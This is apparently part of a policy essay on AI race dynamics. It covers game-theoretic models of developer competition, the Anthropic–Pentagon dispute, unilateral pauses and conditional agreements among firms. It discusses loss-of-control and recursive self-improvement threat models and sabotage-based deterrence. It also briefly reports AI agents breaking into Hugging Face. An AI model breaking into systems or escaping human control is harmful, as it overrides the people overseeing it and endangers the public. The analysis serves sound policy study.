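| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can then see when cutting precautions would help them win. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind must cut its own precautions to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 therefore gives a safety level of 0.3 at enmity 1, or 0.6 at enmity 0.5.

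Extra teams usually add to the danger. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team rarely beats many competitors. With µ at 10 and *e* at 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

### When rivals would both hold back

Each team in this model chooses only once, so none can respond to a rival's restraint. Researchers later built models to study when two rivals would both prefer to slow down.

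In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the danger to everyone. A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the normal pace therefore gains an expected (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*.

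Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3, so the extra benefit is 1.2. If *c* is 1, accelerating is the dominant strategy and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 2, the race is a stag hunt. Each country gets 7 if both keep to the normal pace, and a country that accelerates alone gets 6.2, so mutual restraint is stable. But if its rival accelerates, a country gets 5 by accelerating and 3.8 by holding back, so a race is stable too.

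In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, is a stag hunt. States have a reason to race only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But the greater that advantage, the more dangerous the race, because a losing state has more reason to attack first, and an AI that could overpower every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it.

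Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, provide formulas for how bad a catastrophe must look before states would pause. In one case, two evenly matched states compete for a winner-takes-all prize, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. A mutual pause then becomes stable once each state considers a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A mutual race also remains stable until that ratio reaches about 8.9, at which point each state would pause even if the other raced.

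*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, either racing or restraint can be stable. If it is high, endless racing is no longer stable, because even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by slowing for a while. In the cooperative outcome, the leader pauses until its rival catches up, and both then advance in step with safety research. The leader will wait for its rival only if safety research is not too far behind.

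This model reverses the earlier result about information. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal AI models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can use what they know only to decide how much caution to drop. Real developers release new models repeatedly and respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide for them.

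### The two problems compared

| | Race to build AGI | Spread of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Players | A few developers and states | Thousands of firms, and many individuals |
| Finish line | Possibly, if the first AGI gives its owner a lasting advantage | None |
| Who bears the cost | Everyone, including the winner | Mostly customers, workers and the public |
| Whether a lead helps | The leader can slow down and still win | One firm's lead gives the others no extra time |
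| Undoing a mistake | Perhaps impossible | Usually possible for one firm, harder once all depend on agents |
| Spotting a cheat | Large data centres are visible, but internal models are not | Weak review looks much like careful review from outside |
| Price of restraint | Perhaps the whole prize | Some savings and customers each year |

The race to build AGI has an end point, which affects whether rivals can punish a country that stops holding back. Abraham and colleagues show that two countries can sustain restraint over many rounds if each threatens to accelerate once the other does. But AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, so a country that accelerates at the right moment escapes punishment. Competition between banks has no final round, but each bank has too many rivals to watch, and one that retaliated by dismissing its own reviewers would hurt the careful banks as much as the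 bank it meant to punish.

Because a disaster in the race would also ruin the winner, selfish developers have some reason to avoid it, and an agreement among them could greatly reduce the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories in the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes, based on a scenario rather than measurements, that racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, if they followed the common rule that best served their own joint interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. By contrast, the ten banks in the previous section's example bore so little of the harm they caused that even a perfect agreement among them would have done little for society.

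The same difference changes the effect of a warning. Convincing evidence that AGI is dangerous could turn a prisoner's dilemma between developers into a stag hunt, because each would see a larger threat to itself. By contrast, a bank that learns its agents are eroding human control learns mainly about harm to other people.

The bank loses less by holding back, though, than a state would in the race to build AGI. In the layoff model, a firm that held back alone gave up about 5% of a yearly wage for each position. A government could compensate firms for a loss of that size, but nobody could compensate a state that believed it was giving up its independence.

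Mistakes in deployment are also easier to correct, at least at first. A bank can withdraw a faulty agent and rehire staff, unless so many banks have dismissed their reviewers that few trained people are left. A developer that loses control of a very capable AI may not get a second chance.

Katzke and Futerman think that a large AGI project would be hard to hide from a rival state because its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers' activity would reveal it. Outsiders would find it harder to tell what a developer is doing with a data centre it already has. The deployment of agents is hard to monitor mainly because there are so many places to look. A regulator could plant errors in one bank's files and see whether the bank's reviewers caught them, but it would have to repeat the test at every firm whose decisions mattered.

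### Remedies that suit one problem

A developer with a six-month lead over its nearest rival could spend three of those months on testing and still release first. When thousands of deployers are each deciding how much to delegate to agents, none has a lead it can use this way. The bank with the best agents could use some of its profits to keep its human reviewers, but its rivals could still dismiss theirs.

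Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge or join common projects to reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. In their example with no information, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 80% to 50%. Merging thousands of deployers into two would be a drastic way to protect human control, because it would give two companies the power that people wanted to keep.

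Openness can slow the race to build AGI but worsen the problems caused by the spread of agents. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately published all their findings would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger added by its own research, because its findings would advance everyone's models. Gan notes that real publication is delayed and incomplete, and also reaches foreign rivals. Even perfect openness among developers would spread powerful abilities to many more deployers, including reckless ones.

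Some remedies for the spread of agents would not affect the race to build AGI. A tax on each task that a bank automates, or a rule that a person must approve certain refusals, applies when firms use agents to serve customers. A developer could comply with every such rule and still train a far more capable model inside its own data centre.

### How each problem feeds the other

Developers fund the race partly with income from customers who deploy their agents, and partly with money from investors who expect that income to grow. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin noted in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. He argued that even if their leaders sincerely wanted to slow down, the likely market reaction gave them a strong incentive not to.

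If customers delegated less, developers would earn less and could buy fewer chips later. In the short run, however, less delegation might speed up the race. Gan points out that serving customers and doing research use the same chips, so a fall in demand could free some for research. It is therefore uncertain how much or how soon a limit on deployment would slow the race.

The race drives deployment more directly. Each new frontier model lets deployers profitably hand more work to agents, and open-weight models offer similar abilities some months later. A developer that wins one stage of the race therefore determines much of what thousands of others will soon be able to do. Racing may also leave them less prepared for these abilities, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race promotes secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder.

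AI developers face both problems. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026. A developer that lets agents design experiments and train the next model is also a deployer, and like the bank, it is tempted to drop human review that slows the work.

### Whether automated research makes the race decisive

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same. If this greatly speeds up progress, the first developer to start it might gain a lead that nobody can close, and decisions by banks and other deployers would matter much less.

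In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a developer making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of development into a year. Controlling this process would require good safeguards from the start, but present safeguards are unreliable, and nobody could safely rehearse the later stages at full scale. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that running it at full speed would probably lead to loss of control, but they expect states to be tempted anyway because the winner might dominate the others.

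Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence. A state that sees a rival bidding for dominance would threaten to sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks that spoil its training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Because each state would expect this response, none would try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear which actions would bring which response, place data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

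Other analysts doubt that such threats would keep the peace. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage was the dominant outcome, although both countries would have grown faster by cooperating. Adding the option of a pre-emptive strike made the game less stable. According to a critique published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, deterrence fails in a winner-takes-all race if a government fears losing sovereignty more than destruction. The spread of agents adds a further difficulty. If a data centre serves banks and hospitals as well as researchers, an attack on it would also stop the agents that the banks and hospitals use, so carrying out the threat would do more harm and the victim would be more likely to retaliate.

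Deterrence of this kind does little about deployment, because there is no single project to sabotage when thousands of firms each drop a few reviewers. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that people could also lose control through gradual delegation. They look to law to deal with everyday agents, and propose controls on chips and on access to model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

Warnings about recursive self-improvement became much more common in 2026. In June, Anthropic warned that AI could soon start improving itself, but some critics were unconvinced (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). In September, ABC News reported that leading laboratories thought recursive self-improvement was near (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). Later that month, AI pioneers warned that the chance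 to act might disappear once it began (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) criticised Anthropic, which had itself called for a slower pace.

Staff at AI developers can see unreleased work by their systems, so their warnings deserve weight, but the size of any research speed-up is still a forecast. More than a thousand of them acknowledged in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the speed-up is hard to predict. It depends largely on whether ideas or computing power limits research. Ten thousand artificial researchers could produce ideas quickly and then have to wait for the same chips to test them. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace, although better models also make each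 chip more productive.

The opposing view is that the way AI spreads through society matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption, and Kulveit and colleagues, who fear a gradual loss of control, disagree about the danger but both focus on deployment. Katzke and Futerman give a reason why gradual progress would make a decisive win unlikely. Knowledge would leak across borders as it accumulated, and a country could stay competitive by using AI well even if others invented it. Abraham and colleagues note that China may already emphasize widespread adoption more than the United States does.

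Measuring how the gap between the best developer and its followers changes as AI does more of the research would help decide between these views. If the gap grows from months to years, a few developers and governments will make the most important choices before most deployers can make theirs. If followers keep catching up within months, each new ability will soon reach thousands of deployers, and control will depend on how they use it.

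The premise that one firm's restraint does not change what other firms do is also less likely to hold for developers than for deployers. A leading developer has few rivals, and they watch it closely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, its decision to slow down can lead a rival to do the same, whereas in the layoff model each firm's best choice doesn't depend on what other firms do.

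## What one firm achieves by refusing, withholding or stopping

A firm that holds back can affect the outcome in three ways. It directly changes what its own models and agents do, it may set an example that rivals follow, and it may send a signal to governments, which can bind the rivals that do not follow. The premise that one firm's restraint does not change what the rest do concerns only the second and third effects, so a firm could prevent a great deal of harm directly even if no rival became more careful.

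### Anthropic's refusal to the Defense Department

Anthropic worked for the American military before their dispute. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), it signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The military used Claude for intelligence analysis and simulation, among other things.

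Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the dispute over them, drawing on a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term. The department threatened to drop Anthropic from government contracts and label it a supply chain risk. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon*, officials might also have invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the government give orders to private industry.

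Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI had its own agreement with the department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI believed its deal had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. It also told the government that it opposed labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

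Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. In a memorandum, a senior official doubted that Anthropic would keep its software running, and cited the company's refusal, its ability to alter Claude's guardrails, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. President Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

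Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one designation and Trump's order on 26 March. She ruled against the government in August. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that she found officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government.

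In Washington, an appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the needs of a military in an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

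Anthropic described the harm from the designation differently to customers and to judges. On 5 March Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. In court, the company put its losses at billions of dollars of business, plus damage to its reputation before a planned share sale, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had reason to play down the harm when addressing customers and to stress it in court, so the true figure is uncertain. But even a loss of $1 billion would be five times the value of the original contract.

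### What the refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal directly prevented the department from using Claude for the two purposes the company objected to. Once the department began removing Claude altogether, Anthropic also lost its influence over the military work it had been willing to support.

The department needed only one capable supplier to agree to its terms. Refusal to supply is therefore a weakest-link good, meaning that it denies the department a model only if every capable developer refuses. Suppose four developers have good enough models and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If one of them becomes certain to refuse, the chance rises only to 51%. A refusal by an established supplier can still cause a delay, since the department allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, but only until a replacement is working.

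Whether OpenAI was a less restrictive replacement depends on its contract with the department. If the contract firmly bars the same uses, the department accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. If not, the department took only one day to get what Anthropic had refused. The Intercept (2026) noted that OpenAI had offered no public proof that the contract enforces its limits. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about domestic surveillance misleading "at best". Altman wrote that the department already reflects the principles in law and policy. If the contract only repeats existing law and policy, the government could loosen the limits by changing either one. Publishing the full contract would settle most of these questions.

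Even firm limits in OpenAI's contract would be weak evidence that OpenAI had followed Anthropic's example, because it might have asked for them anyway. Altman described the prohibitions as among OpenAI's most important safety principles, and OpenAI said that several other leading developers generally shared its red lines.

Officials took the refusal as a sign that Anthropic was unreliable. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic made a similar point when it asked for the rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

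In this case, one firm's restraint may have made others less willing to show restraint themselves. A rival weighing its principles against a contract must now also consider the risk of a designation. The August ruling limits that risk, because Lin blocked both the government-wide ban and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The remaining designation covers only work for the department. A developer with few military customers might still decide that the risk is small enough to refuse.

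### Withholding a model

A developer can also decline to release a model. OpenAI did so in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker calls this decision "rather silly" in hindsight. The case illustrates that if a developer withholds a model too early, people may take the next warning less seriously.

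The benefit of withholding a model lasts until somebody else offers a similar one. In computer security, defenders have a few months to repair their systems before open-weight models catch up with closed ones, or less if another developer sells an equivalent sooner.

Withholding can also lengthen the lag, because rivals need access to a model to copy it through distillation. A small group of trusted users is easier to watch than millions of customers, though any member of that group could still leak what they learn.

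Declining to release a model is a much weaker restraint than declining to build it. The developer can still use the model internally, including to speed up its own research, and may end the delay with a bigger lead. Rivals who learn that the model exists also learn that it can be built, which might encourage them to spend more on catching up.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes that a careful company can change its competitors' behaviour by competing with them, calls this a "race to the top", and gives it as one reason for founding Anthropic. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and published analyses of risk can help the public oversee the industry. Amodei stresses that the aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market pressure to spread them, not to build safe AI faster than others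 build unsafe AI.

Much of this pressure comes from hiring. When a researcher chooses Anthropic over rivals because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks the researcher to tell those rivals why. He reports that "almost without fail", once a few recruits have done this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure. If he is right, one firm's restraint changes what other firms do for at least some practices.

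Competition for staff should work best at spreading cheap safety practices. If a practice costs a rival $20 million a year but keeps five researchers worth $10 million a year each from leaving, adopting it saves the rival $30 million a year. A pause that cost the rival $1 billion would have to win it a hundred such researchers to pay for itself. Competition for staff could therefore lead firms to test better or be more open about risks without ever making them willing to stop.

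How much researchers can influence companies by choosing where to work also depends on what they can see from outside. A candidate can check whether a company publishes risk reports, but cannot easily check how much attention its managers give them. Researchers also have this influence only while companies need them. If AI takes over more of the research, losing a few candidates will matter less to a company, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes to lose their force when agents do most of the work.

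The evidence is mainly Amodei's own experience. He has recruited thousands of people, so he is well placed to notice a pattern, but he also has an interest in believing that his company improves the others. He does not identify X, so outsiders cannot compare when different companies adopted it. A fair test would check whether practices that recruits had praised to rivals spread faster than similar practices they had not mentioned.

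The recent practice of admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access, fits the account. Anthropic committed to it on its own, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry. But AI agents had also just broken into Hugging Face, so officials had other reasons to act.

Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company, because a leader can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A better model gives rivals something to copy and attracts investors who fund the next one. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on balance, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

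He also notes that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in front, which weakens the case for pushing to the frontier. That case depends on how much more influence a company gains by moving from second place to first, compared with how much the move speeds up the field. A close second might influence hiring almost as much as the leader while putting less pressure on other companies to move faster.

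### Promising to stop

Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He wants democracies to build powerful AI before authoritarian states do, expects it to bring great benefits, and thinks people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Such a promise is hard for others to rely on because whether its condition is met is decided by Anthropic, using evidence that outsiders mostly cannot see. If Anthropic's managers came to believe that safe development was impossible, they might by then have investors, customers and staff who needed them to conclude the opposite. Even a rival that trusted Amodei completely would not know when the promise would take effect.

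The promise is also in tension with Amodei's views on national policy. On 6 December, he said that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). If Anthropic concluded that nobody could build the next generation of AI safely, but Chinese developers carried on, the promise would require the company to stop, while his policy view would have the United States continue. Anthropic could hold both positions by stopping while its American rivals went on, but it would then give up its place in the race he thinks democracies must win.

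### The case against stopping alone

In November 2026, a dispute broke out over whether companies should stop without waiting for others, after the essayist Scott Alexander posted *Against SURA* on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. SURA was his name for the strategy "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to Alexander, as quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters believe safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue. He says they also believe that concerned employees should quit, whether they work on making AI more capable or on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, and that a country should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

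Alexander would most like a pause that everyone, including governments, agrees to. If that fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to arrange a pause among themselves. Those companies would first build up a lead over less careful developers, then stop near the point where AI becomes truly dangerous. They would use the lead to make one system safe and release it just before the others caught up. He calls efforts towards a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He thinks Plan A will probably fail, so people should not ruin Plan C to improve Plan A's chances.

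Alexander's key premise is that a careful company's lead is worth more than the delay it could cause by stopping. Suppose such a company is six months ahead of a careless one. If it stops for good, dangerous AI arrives six months later than it otherwise would, built by a developer that will not spend time on safety. If it continues, it builds dangerous AI first and has six months to work on safety before its rival catches up. The world gets about the same amount of time either way, but under Alexander's plan careful people spend it studying the dangerous system itself.

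Alexander therefore has a good case if we count only direct effects. A company further back would delay the danger even less by stopping, because others would reach the dangerous point first. But the calculation assumes that the leader's progress does not help its rival. If the rival would arrive three months sooner because it can copy the leader or raise more money, the careful company can use only three months of its lead, and the world has lost the other three. The plan also requires the leader to recognise the dangerous point, stop despite commercial pressure, and keep control of the system while studying it.

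Decker agrees with Alexander. In his view, companies can reduce the risk by monitoring training more closely or delaying when something looks dangerous, but these steps are costly, and only companies with a lead and some market power can take them. He expects that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race supports him, because when all capabilities are public, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

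However, a rival catching up need not be harmful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that waits for its rival can bring about a joint slowdown if the danger is great enough. Decker must therefore also assume that trailing companies would exploit a pause whatever the leader did next.

Decker also thinks it is too early to pause. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, although he expects costly hacking, and he would rather save the lead for later. Waiting makes sense only if a short pause at the right moment would be enough, because if making advanced AI safe takes many years, a pause that starts when the danger is near leaves too little time. He also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause would become permanent. This objection applies only to a pause that requires proof of safety to end, and companies could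 instead agree on a fixed date or a lower standard. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though he promises that his views are independent.

### Objections to Plan C

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, starts from the position that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He accepts that a global pause may fail and that people should prepare for that, which he regards as Alexander's strongest point. But he denies that campaigns for stopping do much damage to Plan C. He thinks they would if everyone followed SURA completely, but he expects reasonable versions to help both plans a little at the margin, although he is unsure.

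The effect of resigning may well depend on how many people do it. Suppose a developer has 100 people working on safety. If one resigns publicly, the other 99 can still do most of the safety work, and the resignation may bring the danger to politicians' attention. If 90 resign, the company may carry on with almost no one left to argue for caution, and the ninetieth resignation adds little to public awareness. Mowshowitz could therefore be right about the next few resignations and Alexander about a mass resignation.

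Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he judges conduct by whether the world would be better if everyone acted the same way. By this standard, a strategy should favour people who are right over people who merely think they are. Rational debate at its best does this, because good evidence helps true claims more than false ones. Buterin thinks Plan C fails the test because any group can decide that it is the careful one and must therefore get ahead of the rest. He thinks that, despite its more thoughtful tone, Plan C amounts in practice to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls for America to dominate AI.

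He blames a move from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, in which a few people make plans for the world instead of seeking terms others could accept. The objection is also practical. If five developers each believe they are the most careful and each follows Plan C, all five race, even though at most one of them can be right. The unilateralist's curse describes a similar error, in which the most optimistic member of a group acts for everyone.

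Buterin's standard, however, does not by itself imply that a firm should stop alone. The world might be safer if everyone in the industry stopped, but Alexander asks what to do when they will not. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace 2026), he says that mutual agreement was always his first choice. He compares SURA to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

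Pace, another LessWrong contributor, thinks these comparisons leave out the danger created by the supposedly better side. He imagines a world in which anyone who fires more than 100 nuclear weapons causes human extinction. One country is secretly building enough to threaten everyone, so another races to build its own stockpile first. Pace doubts that anyone should reward the second country for its better intentions.

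Much of this disagreement is about whether a careful developer replaces a careless one or adds a second source of danger. Suppose the careful developer's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the careless developer's has a 50% chance, and the two risks are independent.

| | Careful developer continues | Careful developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first AI matters, and the careful developer gets there first | 20% | 50% |
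| Both AIs can cause a catastrophe | 60% | 50% |
| Both can, but the careful developer's AI halves the danger from the other | 40% | 50% |

Alexander's comparisons fit the case in which only the first AI matters, and Pace's fit the case in which each AI adds its own danger. Amodei's view is closer to the last case, since he expects carefully built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. The answer therefore depends on how well AI can defend against AI. It would also change if the careful developer's own risk were higher than its managers believed. If that risk were 40% instead of 20%, continuing would raise the total risk to 55% even in the last case.

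### A pause with a way back

Alexander's definition of SURA includes having no plan for what to do if the race continues. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving considers this a strawman, and says that Alexander admits this deep in his post. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a pause that ends if it does not lead others to pause.

In Irving's version, a leading developer announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments aimed at making AI more capable. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition that fits every company, and offers to adapt this definition as others join. If other companies don't join, it resumes training.

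A short trial pause is worth trying at lower odds of success than a permanent stop because it risks less of the developer's lead. Suppose that a developer has a six-month lead and values a joint pause as much as another 12 months of lead. In a two-month trial, it loses two months of lead if nobody follows and nothing if the others do. If *p* is the probability that they follow, the trial is worthwhile when 12*p* is more than 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* must exceed one in seven, or about 14%. A permanent stop that would forfeit the whole lead if nobody followed is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds one in three.

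Irving also disputes that companies would find it easier to agree to pause if others do than to pause alone. Such an agreement commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. A company that pauses alone only has to decide what it will do itself. But at the end of the trial, it also has to judge ambiguous evidence about its rivals. If one announces that it has stopped its largest training run but continues its smaller experiments, the company has to decide whether that counts as following.

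His proposal depends most on why rivals are racing. In a stag hunt, they race because they expect others to, and a visible pause by the leader could change their minds. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would rather catch up, and a rival that knows the pause will end in two months can wait. A trial could help show which situation the developers are in, and the leader would know in advance how long it would be delayed. The test would be imperfect because two months may be too short for a company to win over its board and investors, let alone its government.

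### Signals to governments

One company's pause might influence governments even if no other company follows. Officials have reason to doubt a company that warns of catastrophe while building the technology as fast as it can. They might take its warning more seriously if it stopped, because it would be giving up a great deal.

The forecaster Eli Lifland applies this reasoning to whole countries in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the effort is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international agreement. If they failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race anyway, development would resume as slowly as possible without letting China take the lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very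 small would take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead over China allows, so a slowdown in America alone would not be enough.

The value of the signal depends on how much more likely a sincere government is to send it than an insincere one. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the United States would honour an agreement to slow down. Suppose they also think a sincere United States would have a 50% chance of pausing first, and an insincere one a 5% chance. If they then see a pause, they should raise their estimate from 30% to 81%. A speech in favour of slowing down requires less sacrifice. If a sincere government would give it 90% of the time and an insincere one 60%, hearing it should raise the officials' estimate only to 39%.

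China might not slow down even if it believed the United States was sincere. Its leaders might conclude that they had a chance to catch up, or suspect that American developers had paused because of a technical problem. They would also learn less from a pause by a single American company than from one by the United States, because a company and its government can want opposite things, as the Defense Department dispute showed.

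AsiaOne reported that Amodei called the chance of China joining a global pause "very low" but thought the United States should still try. He would have the United States pause only if China did too, whereas Lifland would use a pause to help persuade China to join. If China's leaders set the same condition as Amodei, each country will wait for the other, even if both would prefer to pause together.

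## Voluntary agreements among AI firms

Two firms may keep racing even if each would slow down if the other did, because neither wants to go first. A conditional commitment could help them, since it is a promise to hold back that takes effect only if enough others make and keep the same promise. Courts would seldom enforce such a promise between AI firms, so it lasts only while each firm expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it.

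### Repeated dealings

In the prisoner's dilemma between two banks, each got 3 if neither delegated and 1 if both did, while a bank that delegated alone got 4. Suppose the banks agree not to delegate, face the same choice every year, and each threatens to delegate permanently if the other does. A bank that breaks the agreement gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year. Keeping the agreement is better if the bank gives each year's result more than a third of the weight it gives the previous year's.

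This assumes that the other bank notices at once. If it takes four years to notice, the cheat collects the extra 1 four times, and the necessary weight rises from 0.33 to 0.76. For AI developers, the weight also depends on how likely another round is. If there is a 25% chance each year that somebody builds AGI and ends the competition, the weight cannot exceed 0.75. An agreement could then survive if cheating were discovered within a year, but not if discovery took four years.

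### Five firms and a threshold of four

Suppose that five developers each decide whether to slow down. A firm that slows down lowers its own payoff by 3 but makes the world safer, which raises the payoff of every firm, including its own, by 1. If all five slow down, each gains 2. But a firm that slows down alone loses 2, and whatever the others do, a firm that speeds up again regains 3 and loses only 1.

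In his essay on hockey helmets, Schelling looked for the smallest group whose members would come out ahead by holding back together, even if nobody else joined. Here, if *k* firms slow down, each of them gets *k* − 3, so the smallest such group is four. Each firm could therefore promise to slow down if at least three others make the same promise. If all who promise keep their word, one firm's results are:

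| Other firms that sign | This firm signs | This firm does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

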